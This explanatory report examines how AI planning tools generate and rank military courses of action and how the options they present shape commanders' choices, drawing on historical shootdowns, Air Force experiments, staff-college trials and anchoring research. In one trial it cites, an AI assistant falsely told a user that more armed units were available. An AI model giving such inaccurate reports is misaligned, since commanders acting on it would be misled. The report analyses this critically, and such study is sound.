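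The *Vincennes* had Aegis, a system of radar, computers and weapons controls that recorded the signals it processed. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly described the airliner's flight before investigators had studied the Aegis tapes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's account with the findings of the Navy's inquiry. The last row comes from ADST, an association that collects diplomats' recollections.

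| | First official account | Navy inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet | 10,000 feet |
| Direction | Diving | Climbing |
| Route | Outside its normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |
| Identification signal | Military | Civilian |

The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the *Vincennes*'s tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily, and that data from another American warship, the *Sides*, agreed with them. The *Vincennes* had therefore passed a false account to the top of the US military while its own computers held the correct data.

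Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of how far cadets trust software, uses the case as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. It states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The machine's data were indeed correct, and people under great stress replaced them with something false.

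But the accounts of the inquiry describe the crew receiving correct measurements, not rejecting a conclusion that the plane was an airliner. The identification signal was in a mode that military aircraft also use. Aegis displayed altitude as a number without showing whether the plane was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare one reading with the next. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that sailors misread the radar data and passed faulty information to the captain, Will Rogers. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the inquiry faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told Rogers. It also reports Crowe's statement that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the plane was not joining the fight.

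Rogers said he had believed the plane was a fighter because of information from the system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*. He was in fact relying on people who had misread the system.

The remedy was also better suited to a crew that had misread Aegis than to one that distrusted it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defense secretary announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays that show approaching targets. A better display would have done little if the crew had simply refused to believe a clear identification. Teaching them to trust Aegis more would not have helped either, because they already thought they were reporting what it showed.

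### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot crews twice shot down friendly aircraft because they believed their air-defense system when it misidentified the planes as missiles. On March 23, 2003, the Patriot software classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew thought the missile was heading for them and fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet. On April 2, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking his plane.

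Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, not only those Iraq might have had. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

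A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions in 2005. It judged that Patriot had performed well against Iraqi missiles. But the Army had designed Patriot's largely automatic operation for heavy missile attacks and trained operators to trust the software. In Iraq there were nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its warnings would then have been wrong, a share that crews trained against waves of missiles had no reason to expect.

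The task force also found that the electronic system for telling friend from foe worked poorly, and that Patriot units got too little information from other sensors and headquarters. It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The crews already had the authority to hold fire, but they lacked a second source that could have given them a reason to do so.

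### What carries over to AI

Officers in June 1980 recognized the false attack partly because it made no sense. AI may remove that clue because, as Kahn and colleagues observe, its errors now tend to look plausible. A language model that summarized the faulty messages might well have turned random twos into a sensible account of a small submarine attack. If every headquarters had relied on the same summary, officers also would not have noticed that their screens disagreed. Shared software makes it easier for people to agree on a wrong picture, though they can do so without computers, as Israeli intelligence did before the 1973 war. The sensors' own data would still have exposed the error if officers could see it and knew how to read it.

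AI could also have helped. The hamlet survey generated about 90,000 pages of reports a month, far more than anyone could read. A language model could have searched them for hamlets with good clinics and bad security, though it could not have supplied a lower rating that an advisor was afraid to submit. On the *Vincennes*, a line of text reading "climbing, inside the civilian corridor" might have saved 290 lives. But the same software could also write a persuasive reason for classifying a Tornado jet as a missile, and a crew with one minute to decide would have trouble telling a good explanation from a bad one.

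These earlier systems are least comparable to AI that proposes plans. NORAD's computers reported missiles, and people elsewhere decided how to respond. Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep separate commands for judging whether an attack was under way and for responding to it. Patriot linked detection and response more closely, but its crews chose only whether to fire. An AI decision-support system can identify the enemy, draft several ways to attack and recommend one. If the identification is wrong, every option may rest on the same error, and comparing the options will not reveal it.

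## How does AI generate military plans, and how are the plans judged?

Planning software can search possible assignments of forces for the one with the highest score, prompt a large language model with doctrine and the commander's intent, or generate plans and test them in a simulation. Many systems combine these methods. Each method requires someone to define what counts as a good plan, and the commander may never see that definition.

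Most public evidence comes from research prototypes, US Air Force experiments and trials at staff colleges. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean design study, notes that there are few public evaluations of complete planning systems because of secrecy.

### Searching for the best assignment

Suppose the river-crossing brigade has three battalions, and each can cross in the north, cross in the south or stay in reserve. That makes 27 possible assignments. The brigade has bridging for only one site, which rules out the 12 that use both, and the mission rules out keeping everyone in reserve. The software ranks the remaining 14 by score. A staff could do this on paper, but ten companies with five possible tasks each make almost 10 million combinations.

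The search can find only plans that its designers gave it a way to express. A show of force in the north to cover a crossing in the south is not among the 27, because nobody listed "pretend to cross" as a task.

The scoring formula matters just as much. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, describe a Chinese university prototype that plans air strikes and ranks them by a plan quality score:

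$$PQS=\lambda_1\,MSR-\lambda_2\,CLA-\lambda_3\,\Phi(ADE)$$

Here $MSR$ is the share of simulated runs in which the plan destroys its target, $CLA$ measures average aircraft losses and ammunition use, and $ADE$ measures how far the aircraft strayed from their planned routes. $\Phi$ converts this deviation to a common scale, and the three $\lambda$s are weights.

In an invented example that leaves out the last term, a northern plan has an 80% chance of success and a loss score of 0.5, while a southern plan has a 70% chance and a loss score of 0.2. With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=0.2$, the northern plan scores higher, 0.70 to 0.66. If $\lambda_2$ rises to 0.5, the southern plan scores higher, 0.60 to 0.55. The weight $\lambda_2$ sets how many losses a better chance of success is worth, and most commanders would want to decide that themselves. In the Army's seven-step process, they approve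 the criteria during mission analysis, but a developer may have fixed the software's weights months earlier.

### Prompting a language model

The US Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT, from early 2024, is a simple example of the language-model approach. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and a related model for images, both now several generations old. The prompt gives the model the role of a military commander's assistant and includes excerpts from doctrine on maneuvers such as flank attacks and infiltration (Goecks and Waytowich, *COA-GPT*, 2024). The staff adds the mission, the terrain, and the type and position of every unit on both sides.

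The model returns several courses of action within seconds, each with a name, a purpose and an order for every unit. The user picks one and asks for changes in plain English, and the model rewrites it. The software simulates the plan several times and reports its performance figures only after the commander has approved the final version.

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. A force of 16 units had to cross a river by several bridges and defeat 17 enemy units. Most of the enemy units held fixed positions and fired at whatever came within range, so the plans never faced an opponent that adapted to them. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) summarizes the test and reports that COA-GPT outperformed programs that had learned by trial and error and approached the performance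 of a human expert.

The score gave 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. Losing five units to destroy five therefore left the score unchanged. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models' military decisions, warns that optimizing for enemy casualties or captured ground risks repeating the errors of attrition warfare.

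The human feedback in the test was also scripted. Every plan that received feedback got the same two corrections, one of which was an instruction to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. The results show that the model could carry out a good correction, but the test didn't measure whether a commander with a few minutes to review the plan would have noticed that it needed one.

The Army has kept developing the system. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) reports that soldiers tried it in a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, and that leaders can now convey their intent by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory still calls the system a testbed and says it has yet to study, among other questions, how generative AI shifts the responsibilities of planning staffs.

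### Fighting the plan in a simulation

A language model can write a plan that reads well but sends an aircraft farther than its fuel allows. The IFPV prototype therefore divides the work. One agent proposes routes, another estimates each route's success, losses and duration, and a third writes timed orders for every aircraft. A checker with fixed rules returns any plan that breaks a limit to the third agent for repair. The software then runs the finished plan many times against a simulated air defense.

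Plans from this process succeeded in 61% of runs, against 49% for plans written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the success rates depended heavily on the opponent. On the easier setting, plans by another model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, succeeded 4% of the time against IFPV's own trained opponent, about 7% against a simple rule-based one, and 67% against GLM-5, a general language model. The 67% is uncertain because every average that Huang and colleagues report for the GLM-5 opponent is a multiple of one-third, which suggests as few as three runs. Even so, a commander who sees a simulated success rate needs to know how good the simulated enemy was.

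*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype of the same name for leaders of small units, who may have only a few hours to plan. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with random moves and gradually repeats those that earn points. The program controlled a simulated squad of about ten soldiers with orders to destroy an enemy squad in a mock village. It had to finish running within six hours on a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000.

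All five versions finished in under four hours, and none achieved the ratio of enemy killed to friendly survivors that the mission required.

| Version | Average points | Enemy killed per run | Friendly losses per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer points for kills and losses | 2.04 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Slower learning | 1.77 | 0 | 1.0 |

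The three highest-scoring versions never killed anyone, so a leader who saw only the scores would have picked one of them. Corbett thinks the program settled too early on routes that were only locally good. The scoring may have encouraged this. Killing ten enemy soldiers without loss earned 9.5 points, including the bonus for destroying the squad. Each move toward the enemy earned 0.002, so a squad that kept approaching for all 5,000 steps of a run could collect about 10 points without firing.

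Corbett now proposes having the software start from the leader's own plan and improve it. Nobody has tested this in AGAMOTTO yet. Besides saving computer time, it would have the advantage of making leaders work through the problem themselves before they see the machine's answer.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The most widely quoted comparison of AI and human planners comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these two-week events in Las Vegas, software teams, mostly from companies, build planning tools, and military crews solve simulated problems with and without the tools. In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger version, called MASH, that linked several tools together.

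| Event | Task | With software | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 3 options in 16 minutes |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best tool | About 19 minutes; 48% viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify possible actions, match weapons, generate courses of action | 5 or 6 taskings in about an hour, by one officer's account | 1 tasking in 50 to 60 minutes |
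| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions against targets, generate courses of action | No published scores | No published scores |

Public accounts of these events don't name the models behind the tools, so readers can date the results only by the events themselves.

The DASH-2 figures come from Major General Robert Claude, who said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that some of the machine's options were not completely viable. For example, a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor when clouds would block its view. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That is encouraging for developers, but it also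 means that a single setting could make a fifth of a commander's options invalid.

DASH-3 produced the more striking result. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the best tool's plans were 97% "viable and tactically valid", against 48% for people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, told Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. People forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the best software kept all of them. Some of the gap is probably real, because military staffs also forget details outside experiments.

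But the 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% appears to describe people in general. Using only the best score makes the software look better than it is, even if all the tools are equally good. Suppose seven tools each produce viable plans 85% of the time, and evaluators score 30 plans from each. By luck alone, the best of the seven will score about 93% on average. Luck on this scale can't explain a gap of 49 points, but it does make 97% a poor guide to what a headquarters would get from a typical tool. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores.

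The people were also at a disadvantage because the organizers deliberately gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and an hour to solve them. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. A real headquarters would have had a specialist to ask. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a war, someone would have to do that work with data that kept changing.

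The DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused problems for the software in DASH-2. Instead, people announced weather effects such as a closed airfield, a practice known as white carding. DASH-3 therefore gives little evidence that the tools had overcome the problem with clouds. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but the organizers were monitoring the output throughout.

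The Air Force also scored the plans itself, and in its public accounts it doesn't give the criteria or say whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. The result would be much more convincing if an outside panel had scored unlabeled plans.

Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If software did all 13 and got each one right 97% of the time, with independent errors, only about 67% of plans would be free of mistakes. People checking between steps could catch some of the errors, but each check would use up some of the time saved. Ohlund said none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use.

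The 2026 events come closer to real planning, but fewer figures are available for them. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying in July that analysis of MASH was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous results. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* dates the latest DASH to July 2026 and cites Henley as saying that the rules of engagement changed partway through and that crews faced ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. A simple viability score would be less useful there because plans need to be judged on how well they handle the trade-offs.

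### Viable plans and the best plan

Viability is the share of the plans on a list that could work, so it doesn't account for plans missing from the list. Suppose the brigade's software offers ten southern crossings that differ only in their starting times. All ten would work, so the list's viability is 100%. The staff offers three plans. One is impossible, one is mediocre, and the third, the show of force in the north with the real crossing in the south, would save many lives. The staff's list has a viability of 67%, but it gives the commander the better choice.

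A commander also needs only one viable plan. If each human plan has a 48% chance of being viable and the chances are independent, a staff that offers three plans has at least one viable plan 86% of the time. The software still does better on this measure, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 97% and 48%. However, the staff has to recognize which of its plans would fail.

Evaluators would need a strong plan from another source to find out whether the software's list included the best plan. They could ask a separate expert team to spend days on the same problem, then check whether the list contained anything as good. None of the published DASH results includes such a test.

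Evaluators could also test models on historical battles. Doumanas and colleagues gave language models and military officers ten real battles without names, dates or places, and compared their analyses with what happened. The models failed to identify any of the battles when asked, so they were probably not just recalling the outcomes. Doumanas and colleagues conclude that models can give valuable support but that AI-led command is premature. Their method tests whether a model understands why a battle went as it did, but it can't show whether an untried plan would have gone better.

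### When there are 300 options for each problem

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need about 50 minutes for one problem and nearly 17 hours for all 20.

If the officer has only the same hour as the software, each problem gets three minutes, enough to look at 18 of the 300 options, or 6%. An officer who starts at the top of the list would never see a brilliant plan in 40th place. If 30% of the options are invalid, as in the DASH-2 case before the adjustment, only the ranking or a separate filter keeps those 90 away from the top.

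This isn't necessarily bad. People use search engines in the same way, and a well-ranked list of 300 plans could easily be better than three from a tired staff. Many of the 300 may also be near-copies, so little would be lost by skipping them. But a longer list doesn't necessarily give the commander more choice, and ten seconds is very little time to notice a problem such as a weapon that can't see through cloud.

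MASH began narrowing the options before it had any complete plans to rank. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes three linked tools. The first recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out each action, and the third took the ranked pairs in turn and added supporting forces. If the first tool did not recommend jamming a radar, for instance, the second would not match a jammer to the task and the third would not build a plan around jamming. Ohlund wants computers to consider every possible effect so that the right commander gets the "highest quality menu of decisions". Whoever sets the ranking rules has much of the control over which plans reach the commander that staff officers used to have.

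### Trials at the staff colleges

Staff colleges, which train mid-career officers, have tested language models on more of the planning process. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the US Army Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students did mission analysis by the usual methods, while two others built AI agents on a Palantir platform, using models equivalent to GPT-4.1. One agent covered the staff estimates, another covered the enemy and terrain, and a third combined their results into a mission statement and criteria for judging plans. A fourth turned everything into a briefing.

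The 14 students took about five hours and the pair took two, or roughly 70 person-hours compared with four. The organizers rated the AI briefing as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% when they excluded the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. They judged the AI's problem and mission statements clearer than the students'.

Equivalence is an odd standard, because it treats the students' briefing as the right answer. An AI briefing that caught a danger the students had missed would score lower for being different. The AI briefing also left out some elements, such as risk assessments, because of gaps in the agents' instructions. If a commander had received only that briefing, its clear writing might have made the omissions harder to notice.

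In a separate trial at the same college, students used a similar model to judge the outcome of each turn in a wargame. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* reports that when the students described every friendly action in detail, the results consistently favored their own side. For the second course of action, they ran two agents in parallel and found the results from the one with a short prompt more realistic. So the wording of a prompt can change which plan appears to win, and a staff that describes its favorite plan most fully may unintentionally give it an advantage.

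The model was also useful for exposing an assumption that the commander would otherwise have inherited from the staff. It estimated that three friendly companies attacking more than five enemy companies would keep 75% of their combat power, which the students thought far too optimistic. The model's explanation cited the artillery and aircraft supporting the attack, whose effect the students had unknowingly assumed would be marginal. When they told the model to treat both as marginal, the estimate fell to 55%. The drop shows that the model was consistent, though the organizers took it as proof that the model's logic was sound. Outside evidence would be needed to show that 75% was right.

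In 2024–25, the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language-model tool in four of its five planning exercises. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) used surveys and usage records to see when students turned to the tool. They did not measure whether the students' plans improved, and they don't name the model.

Students used the tool most during mission analysis and less as planning went on, though those who persisted reported better answers. They also used it more outside their own field. An artillery officer was much more eager to consult it when playing a supply or information planner. In the largest exercise, where many students worked in their own specialties, they often found its answers redundant.

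This makes sense for the students, since a novice has more to learn from a general answer than an expert does. But they relied on the tool most where they were least able to spot its mistakes, and at the stage when a staff sets the assumptions behind every later plan. Chapa and Cantu recommend that planning teams compare their own analysis with the AI's at set points throughout planning. People who know the subject well enough to correct the AI would then see its work.

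## How do the options on offer shape the choice?

When software draws up the list of plans, commanders can still reject all of them. How much that right helps depends on what they can still do after using it. If the fallback is bad enough, a commander will knowingly approve a plan far from the one they wanted.

### Agenda control and the fallback

Political scientists worked this out by studying local budgets. In many American school districts, officials propose a level of spending and voters can only accept or reject it. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) assume that the official wants the largest possible budget, while each voter has a preferred amount and likes a budget less the further it is from that amount. Voters accept any proposal that is at least as good for them as the budget that takes effect if the proposal fails.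 The official therefore proposes the largest budget that will still pass, which may be much larger than most voters want.

The same reasoning applies to a commander choosing how much force to use, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (commit everything). Suppose the commander prefers 4 and minds a plan two steps too strong as much as one two steps too weak. The software's scoring formula gives its highest score to 9. If $q$ is the fallback, the closest plan to 9 that the commander will approve is

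$$x=\min(9,\;4+|q-4|)$$

| What happens if the commander rejects the plan | Fallback | Closest plan to 9 that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy attacks and the brigade must commit everything | 10 | 9 |
| The brigade does nothing | 0 | 8 |
| The brigade carries out a small raid it has already prepared | 2 | 6 |
| The brigade uses a workable plan from its own staff | 5 | 5 |

If the fallback is 10, the commander will approve a plan at 9, because the plan is five steps from what the commander wants and the fallback is six. Given those two options, approving it is the right decision. If the fallback is 5, the commander will reject 9 and everything else above 5. The software and the commander's preference are the same in both cases.

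None of this requires the software to have intentions. A formula that gives little weight to losses will put 9 at the top every time. Even the human official in the original model may mean well. Romer and Rosenthal note that a school superintendent can sincerely believe that more spending would help the community.

Software with a fixed formula is worse at getting proposals accepted than the official, who knows what voters will accept. If the fallback is 0, the software will still offer 9, and the commander will reject it because doing nothing is one step closer to 4. But if developers adjusted the system using records of which plans commanders had approved, it could end up offering 8 without anyone planning it.

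A change in Oregon's school budget rules tested the theory. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected the budget often had to fall back on very low spending, or none. The state then introduced a safety net that let districts keep at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the safety net made it much harder for officials to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

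A good fallback may protect a group less well than a single commander. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who makes a series of offers, with each vote setting the fallback for the next. Under fairly general conditions, the proposer gets her favorite outcome wherever the process starts, because different majorities can approve different steps. A single commander with steady preferences can't be led to an outcome worse than the original fallback, because each step has to be at least as good as the last. A coalition headquarters in which several nations vote on a plan might be more vulnerable to such a series of offers.

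### When the list changes what people want

Unlike the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, commanders facing a new problem often don't know what they want before they see the options, and those options can shape their preferences. In the example above, suppose that seeing the software's top-ranked plan, at 9, moves the commander's preference from 4 to 5. If the fallback is doing nothing, the commander will now accept that plan, although they would have rejected it before.

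Anchoring is the best-documented way the options on offer could shape the choice. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* describes a 1995 experiment in which people first said whether the Mississippi River was longer or shorter than a given number of miles, then estimated its length. The median estimate was 300 miles among people shown the number 70 and 1,500 among those shown 2,000.

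Anchoring has held up much better than many findings in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remains large after a correction for unpublished failures. With an effect of that size, the average person who saw a high number gives a higher answer than about 80% of those who saw a low one. The effect shrinks or disappears when people happen to see a number but don't have to compare anything with it. A preprint of the same analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reports weaker effects among people who know the subject, which is encouraging for experienced commanders.

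There is less agreement on what makes anchoring worse. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, found that a heavier mental load strengthened it. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a study in which neither mental load nor a warning made a difference. These findings may be compatible, because the metastudy gave people their anchors, while the experiments behind the FORRT entry concern starting points that people come up with on their own. A machine's plan is closer to a supplied anchor, so a tired staff officer probably has reason to worry about anchoring on it.

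Most of these anchoring experiments use irrelevant numbers. A plan from a competent system contains useful information, so it can be sensible for an officer to move toward it. This makes anchoring hard to detect in a headquarters, because an officer who has learned from the plan may act just like one who is anchored on it.

A default is whatever happens if a person does nothing. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, but when they had to opt out, 82% remained donors. In 2019 Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 default studies and found a fairly large average effect, though it varied a lot between studies. In a headquarters, a finished draft order that needs only a click could work as a default if every other plan still needs hours of writing.

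A decoy is an option that few people would choose but that makes a similar option look better. Suppose the river-crossing brigade has a fast northern plan that uses many resources and a slow southern one that uses few. Adding a second northern plan that is a little slower and uses slightly more resources makes the first northern plan clearly better than at least one alternative, though it gives the commander no good reason to go north. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, varied how they displayed such options and found that decoys worked across the conditions they tested. The effect's strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphics. Other researchers have found that decoys usually stop working when people taste a drink or look at a photograph of a hotel room instead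 of reading ratings. A table of scored plans looks a lot like the displays on which decoys do work, and planning software could easily fill it with slightly worse copies of its top plan.

People are also drawn to the middle of a range. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one. When the researchers added a $470 camera, 57% chose the $240 model. Later experiments have mostly reproduced this effect, but usually with hypothetical purchases, and marketing researchers disagree about how much it matters in real ones. Adding an extreme plan to a commander's list may make the next most extreme one look moderate.

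Shoppers and survey respondents risk nothing like what a commander does, so the size of these effects in a headquarters is unknown.

### The Army War College wargame

On July 18, 2025, researchers at the US Army War College saw something like anchoring in a wargame about the Pacific. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that one team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organizers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start because of problems in earlier games. The players asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed it.

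The AI's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players didn't realize this until thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

The remark suggests deference as well as anchoring, because an anchored player would probably argue that the plan was nearly right, while this one cited the AI's approval as a reason. Holding the AI back at the start didn't prevent the problem. Such a delay is meant to let people form their own view first, which works only if they use the time to develop a plan they could defend.

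However, this was one team with no comparison group, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. A team without AI might also have spent half an hour on a bad first plan, as human planners often do. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now several generations old, so a current model might have caught the shortage. The players did find the flaw themselves.

Another exercise they describe, from July 1, offers some evidence against anchoring. Student strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack, and their final policy was far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation. The recommendation may still have anchored them to some extent, but their policy didn't stay close to it.

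But neither the students nor the machine raised the subject of Taiwan, which the lead instructor thought any answer should address. Wilcox and Metcalf blame this on the way language models reason from past patterns, and they argue that better prompting can't produce unforeseen insights. The exercise only weakly supports such a strong claim, because the students missed Taiwan too, the scenario hadn't mentioned it, and the account doesn't describe anyone asking the model what the proposals left out. A more modest lesson is that people can successfully argue against a machine's proposal and still miss an option it didn't offer.

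People can also largely ignore a machine's suggestions. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) had ten civilians guard a simulated site with and without an AI assistant that recommended the next step. Participants asked it roughly one substantial question per session. In the busy sessions, they resolved about 41% of threats with the assistant and 42% without it, but they investigated only 67% with it, compared with 84% without it, apparently because reading its text distracted them. The trial is weak evidence about commanders because the participants had no military experience and the task was simple. It does suggest that software can shape a choice by taking up attention, even when people don't follow its advice.

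### Obama's three options for Afghanistan

Human staffs framed their superiors' options long before AI. During President Obama's 2009 review of American strategy in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, submitted options to add 8,500, 40,000 or 85,000 troops. Hoffman and Crowther, in a history of the surges in Iraq and Afghanistan, report that some White House officials mocked this as a "Goldilocks" list, with the 40,000 that the military wanted between two options not meant to be chosen. The smallest option would have added trainers and advisers but no combat power. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016) quotes Obama telling the military chiefs, "I have one option that was framed as three options."

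Obama was in much the same position as a voter facing a school budget. The military wrote the list of options, and rejecting all three increases would have left him with the existing situation, which he considered unsustainable. He had helped to weaken his own alternative by ruling out withdrawal.

A rival proposal gave him a wider choice. Vice President Biden wanted a narrower mission against al-Qaeda, and General James Cartwright, the second-ranking officer on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, developed a version with about 20,000 troops. This is probably why Davidson and colleagues list the three options as 20,000, 40,000 and 85,000. Admiral Mike Mullen, Cartwright's superior, didn't want to send it to the president. "We're not providing that," he told Cartwright, according to the journalist Bob Woodward's account, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Woodward*.

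The proposal reached Obama anyway. After nine meetings and about 25 hours of discussion, he put together his own plan: 30,000 troops, up to 3,000 more if Defense Secretary Robert Gates needed them, narrower goals, and a withdrawal starting in July 2011. The 30,000 is halfway between 20,000 and 40,000, which fits the tendency to favor middle options. Ordinary bargaining would explain it just as well, since Gates had been looking for a compromise.

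*Strategic Studies Quarterly*'s review of Woodward's *Obama's Wars* concludes that the president could basically only approve one of two military alternatives, which differed mainly in the number of troops. But he also changed the goals and added an end date that military officials had not wanted, so his decision went beyond choosing a troop level.

A staff can give its superior only one real option without meaning to steer the decision, just by doing what its training requires. Davidson and colleagues explain that detailed military planning takes so long that staffs often have time for only one full plan, which they present with less detailed "high" and "low" variants. Officers also learn to give their best military advice, while presidents usually want a range of choices before they settle on a goal.

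### What is different about software

Human staffs also narrow the choice, so AI is a bigger problem only if it does so differently. One difference is scale. McChrystal's list framed one decision, but the designers of a widely used planning tool can influence thousands with a single setting. If they give losses too little weight, the tool may rank high-loss plans first at every headquarters that uses it. But they can also correct a mistake everywhere at once, which no army can do with the habits of its staff officers.

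Shared software could also make it harder to find a rival plan. Obama got a fourth choice because Biden and Cartwright disagreed with the officers who wrote the list. If three staffs each have a 30% chance of missing the best plan, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it about 3% of the time. If they all choose from a list produced by the same software, and that list has a 30% chance of leaving the plan out, they will all miss it 30% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because officers from the same army make similar mistakes even without shared software. Researchers could measure the difference by giving several staffs the same problem, with and without shared software, and counting how many truly different plans they produce.

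The criteria behind software's options may also be harder to see. Everyone in the 2009 meetings knew that Mullen and McChrystal wanted 40,000 troops, so Obama could allow for that when they advised him. A commander looking at a ranked list may not know that it favors speed over limiting losses. But designers can make software more open than a human adviser by displaying the weights in its scoring formula, whereas a general may not be aware of all the reasons behind a recommendation. This is harder with language models, which have no such formula to display.

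Finally, a staff officer can answer questions. When Obama complained that he had only one option, the people responsible for the list were in the room. A commander can also question a language model, without the resentment or career worries a human officer might have, but its answers may be false. In the trial by Price and colleagues, there was only one armed unit, but when someone asked whether more could go to a threat, the assistant replied that additional units were available. A human officer might also get this wrong, but would usually know how many units there were or be able to find out, and would be accountable for the mistake.

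Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff school, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that people who repeatedly defer to a system lose practice in judging for themselves, even if its advice is good. In the scale-of-force example, the fallback at 5 protects the commander only because the commander knows that 4 is better than 9. A commander who no longer forms a view before opening the list has nothing to compare it with. Ringquist and Thompson argue mainly from Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, so their claim still needs testing in a study that follows officers over several years.

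### Can AI widen the menu?

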